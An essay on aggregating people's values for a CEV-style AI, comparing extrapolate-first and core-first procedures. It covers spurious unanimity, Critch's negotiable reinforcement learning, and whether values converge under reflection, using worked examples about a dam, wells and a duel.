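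Some of these problems could be avoided by not fixing people's weights in advance, but there is a good argument for fixing them. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, require that if two separate groups each prefer one option to another, the combined group does too. They show that, if people's values are varied enough, the only rules that always satisfy this requirement give each person a fixed positive weight, whoever else is in the group. Repeated merging can violate a similar requirement.

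The result depends on a reference point that everyone values equally, which sets the scale. Clean water might work, with a value of 1 for everyone. But reflection can change how people feel about the reference point. If Ben comes to care half as much about clean water relative to everything else, keeping it at 1 means doubling the rest of his numbers, and then the footpath wins. Even if the AI has kept his official weight the same, he now has more influence over everything except water.

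### Cores of ends and cores of actions

In the dam and well examples, core-first gives the same result as extrapolate-first if the core contains shared ends (things people want for their own sake) instead of shared actions. But people can also support the same action for different ends, without anyone being mistaken. Suppose somebody proposes planting willows along the river. Ana wants shade for the passengers on her boat, and Ben wants roots to hold the bank together and protect his field. Neither cares about the other's goal. Both are right about what willows do, and both would still support planting them however much they learned. Under extrapolate-first, the AI therefore plants the willows. Under core-first, it has no reason to plant them, because a core of shared ends includes neither shade nor a firm bank.

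| Proposal | Core of shared actions | Core of shared ends | Extrapolate-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | Adopts | Leaves out | Leaves out |
| Northern well | Leaves out | Adopts | Adopts |
| Willows | Adopts | Leaves out | Adopts |

This could be a serious loss, because a lot of political agreement is like the willow example. Rawls's believer and atheist both support religious freedom, each for reasons the other doesn't share.

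The core could include shared ends and any action that everyone supports on the basis of true beliefs. That would give the right answer in all three cases. But to find out whether Ben's support for the dam rests on a true belief, the AI has to examine his reasons and correct any errors in them, which is the factual part of extrapolating him. The procedure would then extrapolate people's beliefs first, find the core second, and extrapolate their values last.

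Which ends are in the core also depends on how we describe them. Ana and Ben both want the river at "the right level", but if the AI accepts this as a shared end, it will miss their disagreement about what that level is. Shared ends can also conflict. If Ana and Ben both want clean water and low taxes, Ben might oppose a well that serves the first end because he thinks it costs too much. The northern well is an easy case partly because it affects none of their other ends.

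### How close could human extrapolation come?

For facts, it could come fairly close. The AI can estimate what people would want if they knew the truth, without predicting how each of them would interpret the evidence. If Ana and Ben both know that the river will flood, the average of their beliefs is also certainty. Differences in how people interpret evidence matter only on questions where the AI itself is unsure, though there may be many of these. People who learn one fact can still disagree widely about others, as Alice and Bob do after they hear about the outbreak.

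If extrapolation changed only people's factual beliefs, the AI could combine their values separately from their beliefs. It would take a weighted sum of how much each person values every possible river level, then apply the fact that the dam raises the river. This gives the same answer as telling each person that fact first and then adding up how much they value the dam. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) uses a similar separation for groups that are still uncertain, combining values by weighted sums and beliefs by geometric pooling.

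Reasoning is a harder case. People share enough logic and arithmetic for short deductions from unanimous premises to be safe. But CEV might extrapolate fifty years of growing up, which would take many steps, and few premises about contested questions have everyone's support. If the AI settles for majority support, the results of the two orders can differ more with each step.

Values are the hardest case, because the two orders agree only under a very regular kind of change. Some corrections might be regular enough. Suppose everyone gives benefits a year away half the weight they would on reflection. The AI could double that weight in each person's values before adding them up, or double it once in the weighted sum, and the result would be the same. But some people are much more impatient than others. If Ana discounts those benefits by half and Ben doesn't discount them at all, the AI should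 correct only Ana's values, and once it has added them to Ben's it can no longer tell which part to correct.

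## Agreement that rests on different beliefs

Ana and Ben agree about the dam only because one of them is wrong about it, and a core-first AI has to decide whether that agreement counts. One answer is that it does, because an AI shouldn't question people's reasons for wanting something when everyone wants it. This answer rests on what economists call the Pareto principle, the idea that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too.

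### Agreeing for opposite reasons

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) argues that the principle is much too broad. Mongin imagines a poor, traditional country that could be linked by a bridge to a rich, fast-modernising neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and visitors to end the old way of life. The rest love the old way of life, and want the bridge because they expect only a little extra traffic and convenience. An international organisation will build the bridge if the people agree, but Mongin thinks it should give their agreement no weight.

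He argues that anyone who judges on society's behalf needs a reason to prefer the bridge. A bare preference isn't a reason, since it may be only a taste, or the person may have overlooked some of the consequences. The judge therefore has to look at people's own reasons, which here conflict, and the Pareto principle provides no way to choose between them. So the agreement doesn't show that the bridge is a good idea, though it may still be one. The people in the story could all be rational, as could Ana and Ben.

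Mongin extends the argument to cases where everyone knows the facts. Suppose the bridge will certainly end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics welcome the first effect and dislike the second, because the poor might then demand more say in politics. Sentimentalists feel the reverse. If each group thinks the gain outweighs the loss, both support the bridge, but Mongin still gives their agreement no weight.

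This seems to go too far. A baker wants money and her customer wants bread, but that difference doesn't mean their sale needs further justification. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, make a better distinction. Tastes can't be wrong, so they see no problem with trade based on different tastes. If people trade because they have incompatible beliefs, at least one of them may be mistaken. Only agreement that rests on incompatible beliefs is at risk when people learn the facts. The cynics and the sentimentalists would still agree, as Ana and Ben would about the willows.

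### Why a group can't respect every agreement

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives an example in which two gentlemen consider fighting a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so he expects at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 from the duel, and both want to fight.

Now suppose an AI decides for both of them by maximising expected utility. It thinks the first man will win with probability p, and gives his interests weight w and the other man's 1 − w. It values the duel at

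w(6p − 5) + (1 − w)(1 − 6p).

With equal weights this comes to −2 for any p. With unequal weights, the duel can come out above 0 only if p is above 5/6 or below 1/6. If the AI's probability must also lie between the two men's, it can respect their agreement only by siding with one man on both facts and values, accepting his forecast almost exactly and giving his interests more than 97% of the weight.

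This is a small case of a general result. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation*, considered groups that form their beliefs only from members' beliefs and their values only from members' values, and then maximise expected utility. They required that the group adopt any belief all its members share, and that it never choose an option when every member prefers another. They proved that the group's beliefs must then be those of one member, a dictator on all questions of fact.

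Mongin proved a related theorem in 1995. He assumed that the group and all its members maximise expected utility, and that the members differ enough in both beliefs and values. If the group must follow every unanimous strict preference, either its probabilities or its utilities must be those of a single member. If it must also adopt a preference shared by some members when the rest are indifferent, no rule works. Roughly, the proof applies the Pareto principle to one genuine agreement and one spurious agreement, and shows that no compromise can satisfy both.

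Spurious agreements are also plentiful. Suppose Ana thinks a drought is likely, Ben thinks it unlikely, and they want opposite things. A plan that gives Ana what she wants in a drought and Ben what he wants otherwise will appeal to both more than the reverse plan. Mongin shows that in standard expected utility theory, infinitely many such cases can be built whenever people's probabilities differ at all and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. An AI that searched for proposals with unanimous support would find many of this kind.

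*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) relaxes the requirement that the group maximise expected utility, so that social preferences can take account of people's different beliefs more flexibly. The paper still finds conditions under which respecting every agreement means ignoring some individuals. Giving up some of the agreements therefore looks more promising than relaxing the requirement.

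### Counting agreement only where people share probabilities

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler propose counting an agreement only if it concerns options whose possible outcomes are given the same probabilities by everyone. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be indifferent too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's probabilities are a weighted sum of individuals' probabilities, with weights that add up to 1, and its utilities are a weighted sum of individuals' utilities. The theorem allows a dictator, since weights can be zero, but further conditions can ensure that every weight is positive. With equal weights, society gives each duellist an even chance of winning and opposes the duel.

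This would make core-first safer with little extra work. An AI could leave the dam out of the core as soon as it noticed that Ana and Ben expect different things from the dam, without first working out who is right.

However, the condition excludes some sound agreements along with the bad ones. Suppose the village is considering a roof over its market. People disagree about how often it rains, but they would all want the roof at any plausible figure. The condition leaves out their agreement even though it doesn't depend on who is right about the rain. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler's test does better here, since it accepts a unanimous preference if some belief that everyone could share would justify that preference for each of them. The roof passes this test, but the duel fails because it is justified for one man only if his chance of winning is above 5/6, and for the other only if that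 same chance is below 1/6.

People can also share a probability and be wrong together. In Mongin's example, an urn holds many black balls and a few white ones, say 10%. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each of them how likely they are to have drawn an even number of white balls between them. Someone who drew a white ball thinks the other person probably drew a black one, and so says 10%. If both say 10%, the observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even. Acting on their shared 10% would mean betting against something that their combined knowledge proves.

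*Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses a similar problem that Mongin and Pivato call "complementary ignorance", and points out that geometric pooling can avoid it. In the urn case, the AI would have to pool people's probabilities for each combination of draws. Each person has ruled out every combination in which their own ball is black, so the only combination left is two white balls. Pooling only their answers about odd and even would still give 10%. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) adds that a planner who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the 2004 repair already knows enough to pool their private information. An AI in that position could hardly justify looking for agreement before letting people learn from one another.

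A shared range of probabilities doesn't guarantee a sound agreement either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) gives an example in which two politicians accept the same range, from 0.2 to 0.8, but want different things. One may find a reform acceptable because of what would happen at the top of the range, and the other because of what would happen at the bottom. Their reasons for the reform then conflict even though their beliefs are the same.

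A more serious limitation for an AI is that all these repairs base society's probabilities on the population's beliefs. If everyone in the village thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the dam will fail, society's weighted sum is also 0.2, even if the AI has found a crack. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes a later principle, by Danan and colleagues, for people who have ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones. This principle also limits society's probabilities to mixtures of the ones people already hold. That makes sense for a government with no better source than its citizens, but less sense for an AI that forecasts better than any of them. Yang makes the related point that agreement among a panel of experts is a better guide when there is independent reason to trust the panel.

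An older approach fits this situation better. The economists Mongin calls the ex post school combine people's values for outcomes with the observer's probabilities instead of their own. He complains that the school doesn't explain where the observer's probabilities should come from, but an AI with good forecasts could supply them. This amounts to correcting everyone's factual beliefs before combining their values, which is the factual part of extrapolate-first.

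Critics of the ex post school argue that every outcome is itself a gamble on what happens next, so what looks like a value is partly another belief. Ben, for example, values a low river because he thinks it will keep his field dry, and he values a dry field because of what he expects to grow there. The AI would have to keep correcting beliefs until it reached something Ben wants for its own sake, and it may be hard to tell when it has.

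### Deals that shift influence to the better forecaster

So far, differences in belief have been a reason to distrust an agreement, but people can also use them to make deals. Suppose Ana and Ben want to share an AI. They have told each other everything they know, but Ana still thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.9 and Ben thinks it is 0.3. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks what plan the AI must follow so that they wouldn't both prefer a different one.

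He proves that it must do two things. It has to use Ana's beliefs to judge how well a plan serves Ana, and Ben's to judge how well it serves Ben. It also has to shift weight over time towards whoever better predicted what it observes. Each person's new weight is proportional to

starting weight × the probability that person gave to what the AI observed.

If they start with equal weights and it rains, the products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Rescaled to add up to 1, they become 0.75 and 0.25.

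| | Ana's weight | Ben's weight |
|---|---:|---:|
| Today | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tomorrow, if it rains | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Tomorrow, if it stays dry | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| What each expects for themselves | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The deal appeals to both Ana and Ben because, as the last row shows, each expects to end up with more than half the weight, though they can't both get it. The deal also makes the order matter. If Ana and Ben had found out about the weather first and then agreed to count equally, they would have weights of 0.5 each.

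Critch illustrates the benefit with a cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to their robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from sharing. Critch shows that a robot with fixed weights can't do as well for both.

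But one of them will get 30 and the other nothing, whereas sharing would have given them 20 each. The deal also fails the no-betting test, because Alice gains from it only if the chance of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3. By that test, this is spurious agreement, like the duel. Critch's theorem is sound, but he assumes that the AI should respect whatever people prefer given their own beliefs. Someone who rejects that assumption in the dam case has no reason to accept it here.

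Critch has a practical reason for accepting agreement that rests on different beliefs. One case he has in mind is two nations that could either build a powerful AI together or race to build separate ones, which would leave less time for safety. Each government will judge an offer by what it believes now, so a deal that looks good to both may prevent the race, even if an impartial observer would have preferred different terms.

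Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested how such an agent behaves on a simple grid. Each of two parties wanted the agent to reach a different square. The first party believed that the agent's moves always succeed, and the second believed that each move fails with probability 0.2. On a grid where moves always succeeded, the agent set off towards the second party's square. After eight successful moves, it turned towards the first party's square. The second party had assigned this run a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the first party's relative weight had grown about sixfold. When the agent turned, the second party's estimate of its own future reward fell sharply.

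On a grid where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first party had believed failure was impossible, so its weight immediately fell to zero and could never recover. Desai and colleagues warn that parties who see themselves losing may be tempted to stop cooperating.

### Is the deal fair to people who were wrong?

The case for the deal is that Ben accepted its terms and would have gained a lot from a dry day. If the AI refused to offer the deal, it would be overruling his judgment about a risk he was willing to take.

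Even so, a poor forecast is no reason to care less about Ben's field, and his losses can build up quickly. If Ana and Ben repeat their forecasts and it rains four days running, her weight grows to 81 times his. People with less schooling or worse access to news would tend to lose such bets, and so lose influence over their own lives.

The terms are even worse if the AI already knows the answer. Pitis (2023) notes in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that Desai and colleagues' bargain is socially suboptimal when the agent has better information than the people it serves. If the AI knows that it will rain tomorrow and offers Ana and Ben this deal today, it has chosen to give Ana most of the influence. Pitis suggests trying to unify people's probabilities first, perhaps by using the agent's own. Once Ana and Ben give the same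 forecast, their weights stop changing, and Critch's rule reduces to an ordinary weighted sum.

Critch's assumptions support this. His theorem applies to people who know one another's beliefs and have chosen not to change their minds any further. He lists trading information as an unsolved problem, since Alice might give up some control over the machine in return for learning what Bob has seen. The theorem also doesn't set each person's starting weight, and Critch points out that an AI serving only one person would satisfy it. Few of the world's eight billion people have compared beliefs in the way he assumes, so an AI could reduce most of their disagreements by giving them information.

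Guaranteeing everyone a minimum weight would protect people like Ben. It would sometimes block a deal that both sides want, but that is a small loss if they want it only because their forecasts conflict.

### Settling early as insurance

A better argument for an early settlement doesn't need anyone to disagree about the facts. Suppose two groups will share some resource, and each has an even chance of losing all of it later. Each group values a share s at √s, so the first part of a share matters more than the last.

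If they divide it equally now and keep to the division, each gets √0.5, or about 0.71. If they wait, each has a half chance of 1 and a half chance of 0, which is worth 0.50. Both groups prefer to settle because of a correct belief they share, so the agreement passes every test that the duel and the cake fail.

The benefit depends on how each group values a partial result. If a group values a result in proportion to its share, settling and waiting are both worth 0.50. But a group that wants to abolish some practice everywhere may care little about abolishing it in half the world. If it values a share s at s², settling is worth only 0.25, so it would rather gamble on waiting.

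The argument also applies only if waiting puts a group's share at risk. That could happen if one group might seize control of the AI, or if the AI gave everything to whichever values had majority support after reflection. But if the AI extrapolated both groups' values and then divided the resource equally, each group would still get 0.71. The groups can therefore insure themselves by agreeing now on how much each will count, and the AI can still extrapolate everyone's values later.

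### Would informed people keep the bargain?

Suppose the groups settle, and it later turns out that the first would have won everything. Its members would have refused the deal had they known this, because they could have had 1 instead of 0.71. The other group would still want the deal, so an AI that fully informed both groups first would find no agreement. The settlement therefore belongs in the same cell as the dam in the table of four cases at the start.

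Yet the two agreements are very different. A homeowner whose house never burns down would have saved money without insurance, but buying it wasn't a mistake. The winning group can likewise look back and see that the chances were even. Ben can't say this about the dam. In the weather deal, whether he made a mistake depends on the evidence. If the village's instruments had pointed to a 0.9 chance of rain all along, his 0.3 was a mistake, and he has good reason to think the terms were unfair.

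This suggests informing people about the odds before they bargain, but not about the outcome. The insurance would survive, since both groups already have the odds right. The weather deal would disappear, because Ana and Ben would make the same forecast. This test is harder to apply to values. An AI that has already extrapolated everyone knows how their reflection turns out, so it would have to work out what they would agree to if they did not know this. Somebody must then decide which facts count as odds and which as outcomes, and that choice could favour one side.

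Overconfidence can also prevent a good settlement. A group that thinks it has a chance p of winning everything will accept a share s only if √s ≥ p, or s ≥ p². If both groups put their chances at 0.8, each demands at least 0.64 of the resource, and no division satisfies both. They would then agree to wait, because each expects the other to lose.

*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a voting example of the same problem. Supporters and opponents of an amendment both back a two-thirds rule because each side believes it has more than two-thirds of the voters. People could similarly endorse extrapolate-first if each group was sure that everyone else would adopt its view on reflection. Their agreement on the method would then be spurious too, as would the agreement between Arbital's two scientists if each expected to be proved right.

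## Whether people's values converge when they learn and reflect

The al-Qaeda programmers in Yudkowsky's story advise extrapolating the values of everyone in the world far enough that, they think, all of humanity will see the light of Islam. An atheist might expect the same procedure to end religion. At most one of these predictions can be right, and people might instead go on disagreeing however long they reflect.

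If reflection brings people together, there will be many cases like the northern well, and extrapolate-first will find far more to act on than core-first. If it drives them apart, there will be more cases like the dam, and extrapolate-first may find almost nothing to act on. Core-first could still act on today's agreements, but people would withdraw some of these if they thought for longer. Whether that matters depends on why they would withdraw them. Ben turns against the dam because he learns what it does. An AI would have much less reason to leave the dam unbuilt if he turned against it only because he was in a bad mood when he heard an argument.

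### Why people might come together

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *The Meaning of Right* gives a reason to hope for convergence besides the correction of factual mistakes. Humans share most of their psychology, including a liking for symmetry, simplicity and rules that apply to everyone, and they draw on these shared preferences when they argue about morality. If three people find a pie, all three will think of dividing it equally. Yudkowsky therefore doubts that many disagreements that seem to be about values are impossible to resolve. He thinks that two people arguing about what is right are each roughly approximating what they would believe if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. Those beliefs might be much closer than the current argument suggests, though he adds that they might not be.

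Values might not converge if one of the three is a psychopath who wants the whole pie. The others may be able to bargain with him, but Yudkowsky points out that a bargain isn't the same as agreeing on values.

*The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, a forum discussion, quotes a stronger claim by the AI researcher Nate Soares. He thinks it shouldn't matter who builds the AI, because there should be a "path-independent attractor-well" for good futures, like a valley that a ball rolls into from whichever side it starts. On this view, people who start from different places would end up wanting the same kind of future overall. They wouldn't all have to prefer vanilla to chocolate, since a future with enormous resources has room for people to live in different ways.

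### Why the path might decide the result

During the 2008 discussion of Yudkowsky's essays on ethics, a commenter named Marcello objected that extrapolation may have no stable result even for one person. The arguments a person comes to trust could depend on the order in which they hear them and on their mood at the time. Small early differences could then grow into large differences in what the person values.

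A simple model shows when this would happen. Suppose Ben has accepted one argument for putting people first and one for giving animals equal weight. He then hears a thousand more exchanges between the two sides and accepts one argument from each. Each time, the chance that he accepts the argument for animals equals the share of the arguments he has already accepted that favour animals. If 60% of them do, the chance is 60%.

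Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn. Ben's share settles as he goes on, so he will eventually seem to have reached a firm view, but every possible final share is equally likely. His expected final share rises from a half to two thirds if his mood leads him to accept the argument for animals in the first exchange, and falls to a third if he accepts the other argument. A thousand copies of Ben with the same starting values would end up spread evenly between the two extremes.

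Now suppose Ben has a 70% chance of accepting each argument for animals, whatever he accepted before. More than 99% of his copies will end up with a share between 66% and 74%. Both versions involve the same number of chance events, but the copies scatter in the urn version because Ben's earlier conclusions affect which arguments convince him later. Real people are probably somewhere between the two, since a good argument has some force for most listeners, but people also judge arguments partly by how well they fit what they already think.

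Yudkowsky replied to Marcello that the AI should act only where coherence exists. In the model, the AI could extrapolate Ben many times, notice that the answers vary, and take no action on the treatment of animals. That makes chaos less dangerous, but it doesn't show that the AI would find much coherence, which Marcello doubted.

Other defenders of CEV accept that the result may depend on chance but argue that this is tolerable. If a thousand copies of a thoughtful person lived comfortably together and discussed what the AI should do until a large majority supported some plan, two runs of this process might produce different plans. Either could lead to a world far better than the present one, and neither would turn everyone into paperclips. Extrapolation might also have a stable direction but no stable end point. A person who thought ten times as long might reliably move towards certain values,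 while one who thought a million times as long could end up with any of many different values. In that case, an AI could extrapolate only a moderate distance.

These replies work best if the possible results differ mostly in detail. If some copies of Ben would ban farming animals and others would expand it, choosing a copy at random settles a serious moral question by luck. Core-first then looks more attractive, because people's agreement today is at least their own, while the extrapolated disagreement depends on which path the AI happened to simulate.

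### Can one person agree with himself?

Philosophers were discussing a similar problem before anyone proposed CEV. According to ideal advisor theories, what is good for a person is whatever a fully informed and perfectly rational version of that person would want for them. The philosopher David Sobel made several objections to such theories in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and critics of CEV have applied his objections to extrapolating an individual's values.

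One problem is that a person has more than one possible ideal version. An ideal version of Fred at 20 might give different advice from an ideal version of him at 60. Choosing one version seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires deciding how much weight to give each, which is the same problem that arises between different people.

Sobel also argues that some lives can't be judged without living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to live another with an open mind. Someone who has spent forty years as a monk won't experience a soldier's life as a soldier would. An advisor could try to avoid this by forgetting each life before starting the next and recovering all the memories at the end. But remembering a soldier's life after living many others may be very different from living it, so the advisor may still misjudge it. The process could also drive the advisor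 mad. If we rule out madness by definition, the sane advisor may no longer resemble Fred closely enough to speak for him.

Finally, an advisor used to a nearly perfect existence might conclude that Fred would be better off dead than living his ordinary life, much as a healthy person might judge life after a severe brain injury. This judgment would reflect how far the advisor would fall rather than how good Fred's life is. People typically feel a loss about two to two and a half times as strongly as a gain of the same size, so an AI could partly correct for this by trying to work out how the advisor values Fred's life apart from the feeling of loss.

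Giving each person a parliament could avoid most of these problems. The AI simulates many versions of Fred, starting at different ages and developing in different ways, and they vote and make trades. No version has to live every life, so none needs amnesia, and disagreement between the versions no longer stops the process. But no member can compare all the possible lives, and somebody has to select the members. If most of Fred's possible paths led to madness, a randomly selected parliament would be mostly mad. The worry about the contemptuous advisor also remains.

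Defenders can add that these objections are a bigger problem for a philosophical theory than for an engineering plan. A theory that defines Fred's good has to give the right answer in every case, while an AI only needs a good estimate. This reply helps when Fred's possible selves mostly agree, but when they don't, it is unclear what the AI would be estimating.

Knowing all the facts about Fred also doesn't settle how to idealise him. One AI might give him a thousand years alone in a library, and another might give him a long life among friends who disagree with him. Both versions would be better informed than Fred, but they might reach opposite conclusions. We could let the living Fred decide which possible self has authority over him. That respects his judgment, but a devout person may choose a self who has prayed for longer, and a scientist may choose one who has run more experiments. People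 would then have to agree on what counts as good reflection before we could expect their values to converge through it.

### Agreement at a higher level

Another argument for convergence is that people can share abstract values even if their tastes never change. Suppose one person loves pizza and hates seafood so much that its existence offends them, and another feels the reverse. No menu is perfect for both, but both want people to have tasty food. On this hypothesis, most disagreements disappear if we describe values abstractly enough. At the most abstract level, almost everyone might want a single thing, such as human flourishing.

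A counting argument gives this some support. A more abstract description of the world has fewer things in it, and each can be in fewer states. For example, there are fewer countries than people, and fewer moods a person can be in than ways to arrange the atoms in their brain. Since many concrete situations correspond to each abstract one, some values that conflict when described concretely must become the same value when described abstractly.

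For example, suppose the world could be in any of six states, a to f. Ana likes a best, then b, then c, and Ben likes c best, then b, then a. Both think d, e and f are terrible. If we group a, b and c together as "good food for all", Ana and Ben agree that the AI should bring about one of these states.

Critics reply that the AI has to produce a particular state, and people will disagree again as soon as it chooses one. In the extreme case, if we described states only as "good" or "bad", everybody would agree that the AI should bring about a good one, even if no two people called the same states good. Ana and Ben's agreement that the river should be at "the right level" had the same problem.

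Supporters answer that useful abstractions aren't arbitrary. From a list of the particles in two orbiting stars, we could discover, whatever we cared about, that the system can be described as two bodies circling each other. "Food" may be another such category, one people can recognise even when they disagree about what tastes good. This is a fair reply to the charge that people can group the states however they like. But two people can share a category and still care a great deal about differences within it, and the abstract description leaves out how much they care.

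| | a | b | c | d, e or f | Average of a, b and c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ana, mild differences | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Ben, mild differences | 6 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Ana, strong differences | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Ben, strong differences | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 |

If their differences are mild, both should be satisfied with any of the three states, and b is an obvious compromise. If they are strong, b is nearly as bad for each as the states they both wanted to avoid, and they would rather toss a coin between a and c, which is worth 5.5 to each. They agree on the abstract goal in both cases, so we can't tell from that agreement whether they will be content with how the AI achieves it.

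The hypothesis is more useful for telling an AI what to prevent. Ana and Ben both want to avoid d, e and f, whether their other differences are mild or strong. CEV's original rules also require less agreement for a prohibition than for a command.

### Predicting a population

Yudkowsky suggests that even if nobody can predict what a particular person will value after fifty years, it may be possible to predict what share of humanity will hold some view. If an AI can't model people accurately without making its simulations conscious, avoiding such simulations may limit how well it can predict any individual, but he thinks it might still predict some of a planet's coherent volitions much more reliably. He also guesses that the more obviously necessary an action is, the more likely people's medium-distance volitions are to converge.

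The statistical reason is that independent errors cancel. Suppose each person has an 80% chance of supporting a proposal after reflection, independently of everyone else. In a population of n people, the standard deviation of the share in favour is √(0.8 × 0.2 / n). With about 2,700 people, the share has a 99% chance of falling between 78% and 82%, the range in Yudkowsky's example. With eight billion, it is almost certain to be extremely close to 80%.

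Independence matters a lot here. Suppose there is an even chance that somebody writes a brilliant book defending the proposal, and that 90% of people support it if the book is written and 70% if it isn't. Each person still has an 80% chance of supporting the proposal, but the share who do is now certain to fall outside the range, however many people there are. If the AI extrapolates people together, as CEV does, the same chance events can affect all of them.

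An experiment on musical taste suggests how large this effect can be. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, let more than 14,000 people listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the songs. Others were assigned to one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier listeners in their world had downloaded each song. The worlds began identically, but different songs became popular in each, and success was harder to predict than when people chose alone. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any level of success was possible for the rest. If moral views behave like this, extrapolating a society many times would reliably identify a few very good and very bad ideas, but the success of most others would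 depend on chance. Downloading a song takes much less thought than changing one's morals, so the comparison may exaggerate the role of chance.

A population can also be predictable even if its members disagree. In the Pólya urn model, if everybody starts where Ben did and reflects separately, an AI can predict almost exactly how many will end up favouring animals, but that will be only half of them.

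Yudkowsky also worries that keeping the simulations unconscious might bias the results or stop the AI from predicting certain moral decisions, such as what counts as a conscious simulation. Averaging over more people wouldn't remove a bias shared by all the simulations.

### Is there a shared goal to find?

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reject the search for a deep objective that everyone shares. They think societies contain fundamental disagreements that people cannot resolve by arguing, and that people live together anyway because they have laws, courts, customs and other ways of managing conflict. In their view, an AI should help keep these working.

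They draw on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who distinguished the "thick" morality of a particular culture from a "thin" one that all cultures might share. On this view, people learn their culture's morality as a whole, rather than starting with a common core and adding local customs to it. They may be as upset when someone breaks a purely local rule as when someone breaks a rule that every culture has. A morality that could please everyone would have to be thin, if it existed at all. This is another reason to expect a thin core, so it counts against core-first as much as against CEV.

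Leibo and colleagues also argue that communities differ in what they accept as a good argument. Many distrust long chains of hypothetical reasoning, partly because these leave much room for self-serving mistakes. If that is right, telling an AI to work out what people would think after hearing more arguments doesn't fully specify the task, because the AI also has to know which arguments should count for each community. Two communities could each reason carefully by their own standards and end up with values that differ more than before.

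Their description of CEV is less fair. They say it treats all moral disagreement as the result of misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses our best selves would reject. They also say that the atheist and the fundamentalists in Yudkowsky's story discover a single volition they agree on. But in the story they agree only on a procedure, and the fundamentalists hope it will vindicate Islam. Yudkowsky says it is quite unlikely that there is one grand moral theory to find. CEV needs some important agreements to survive reflection, and it can leave the remaining disagreements alone. Evidence that people disagree about fundamental things today is therefore a reason to expect less from CEV, but it doesn't refute it.

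*Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that we shouldn't expect most people to converge on the correct moral view, if there is one, and also be motivated to act on it. People might agree on something false, or see what is right but prefer to pursue their own interests. If there are no moral facts to discover, there is less reason to expect people to reach the same views through reflection.

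Greater power could also expose differences that now have little effect. Suppose Ana cares most about pleasure and Ben about achievement. Today both want a village clinic, because healthy people enjoy themselves more and get more done. If an AI could fill the world either with blissful people who never do anything or with great artists who are often miserable, Ana would want the first and Ben the second, although neither has changed their mind.

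The Forethought essay is more hopeful about partial convergence combined with trade. If groups care about different things, each can give up what it values less in return for what it values more, so a good future may need only some people to have the right values. It also says that threats could ruin such bargains, since a group might gain concessions by threatening to create something the others abhor. On this view, the outcome depends less on everyone agreeing after reflection and more on the rules for combining values that still differ.

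### What happens when people deliberate

Researchers can't observe an extrapolated person, but they have measured how real people's opinions change when they learn about a question and discuss it. In a Deliberative Poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire and receives balanced briefing material. Participants discuss the issues in moderated small groups, without being asked to reach a consensus, and question experts with competing views. They then answer the same questionnaire again in private.

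Christian List, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean used data from these polls in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013) to study whether deliberation makes preferences easier to combine even when people don't come to agree. They were concerned with majority cycles, which can arise even when each of three people has a consistent ranking. Suppose a village is deciding how much to spend on a well.

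| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Cheap | Medium | Expensive |
| Ben | Medium | Expensive | Cheap |
| Cara | Expensive | Cheap | Medium |

Two of the three prefer cheap to medium, two prefer medium to expensive, and two prefer expensive to cheap, so whichever option the village chooses, a majority prefers another.

If the wells are ordered from cheap to expensive, Cara is the only one who likes both ends better than the middle. Suppose that after a discussion about costs she still wants the expensive well most but now prefers the medium one to the cheap one. All three rankings are then "single-peaked", meaning that each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. The medium well now beats each of the others by two votes to one, so the cycle is gone, although everybody has the same favourite as before.

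List and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along the same line. In the example, this share rises from two of the three people to all three. In the real polls, it also tended to rise after deliberation. The increase was larger on issues that had received less public attention, and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement about which option was best did not generally increase.

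Deliberation made it easier for a voting rule to give a clear answer, but it didn't generally produce the strong agreement that CEV requires for coherence. This is better evidence for extrapolating people's values and then voting than for extrapolating them and then acting only on what people share. It also fits the idea that people can come to agree about what a question is about while still wanting different answers.

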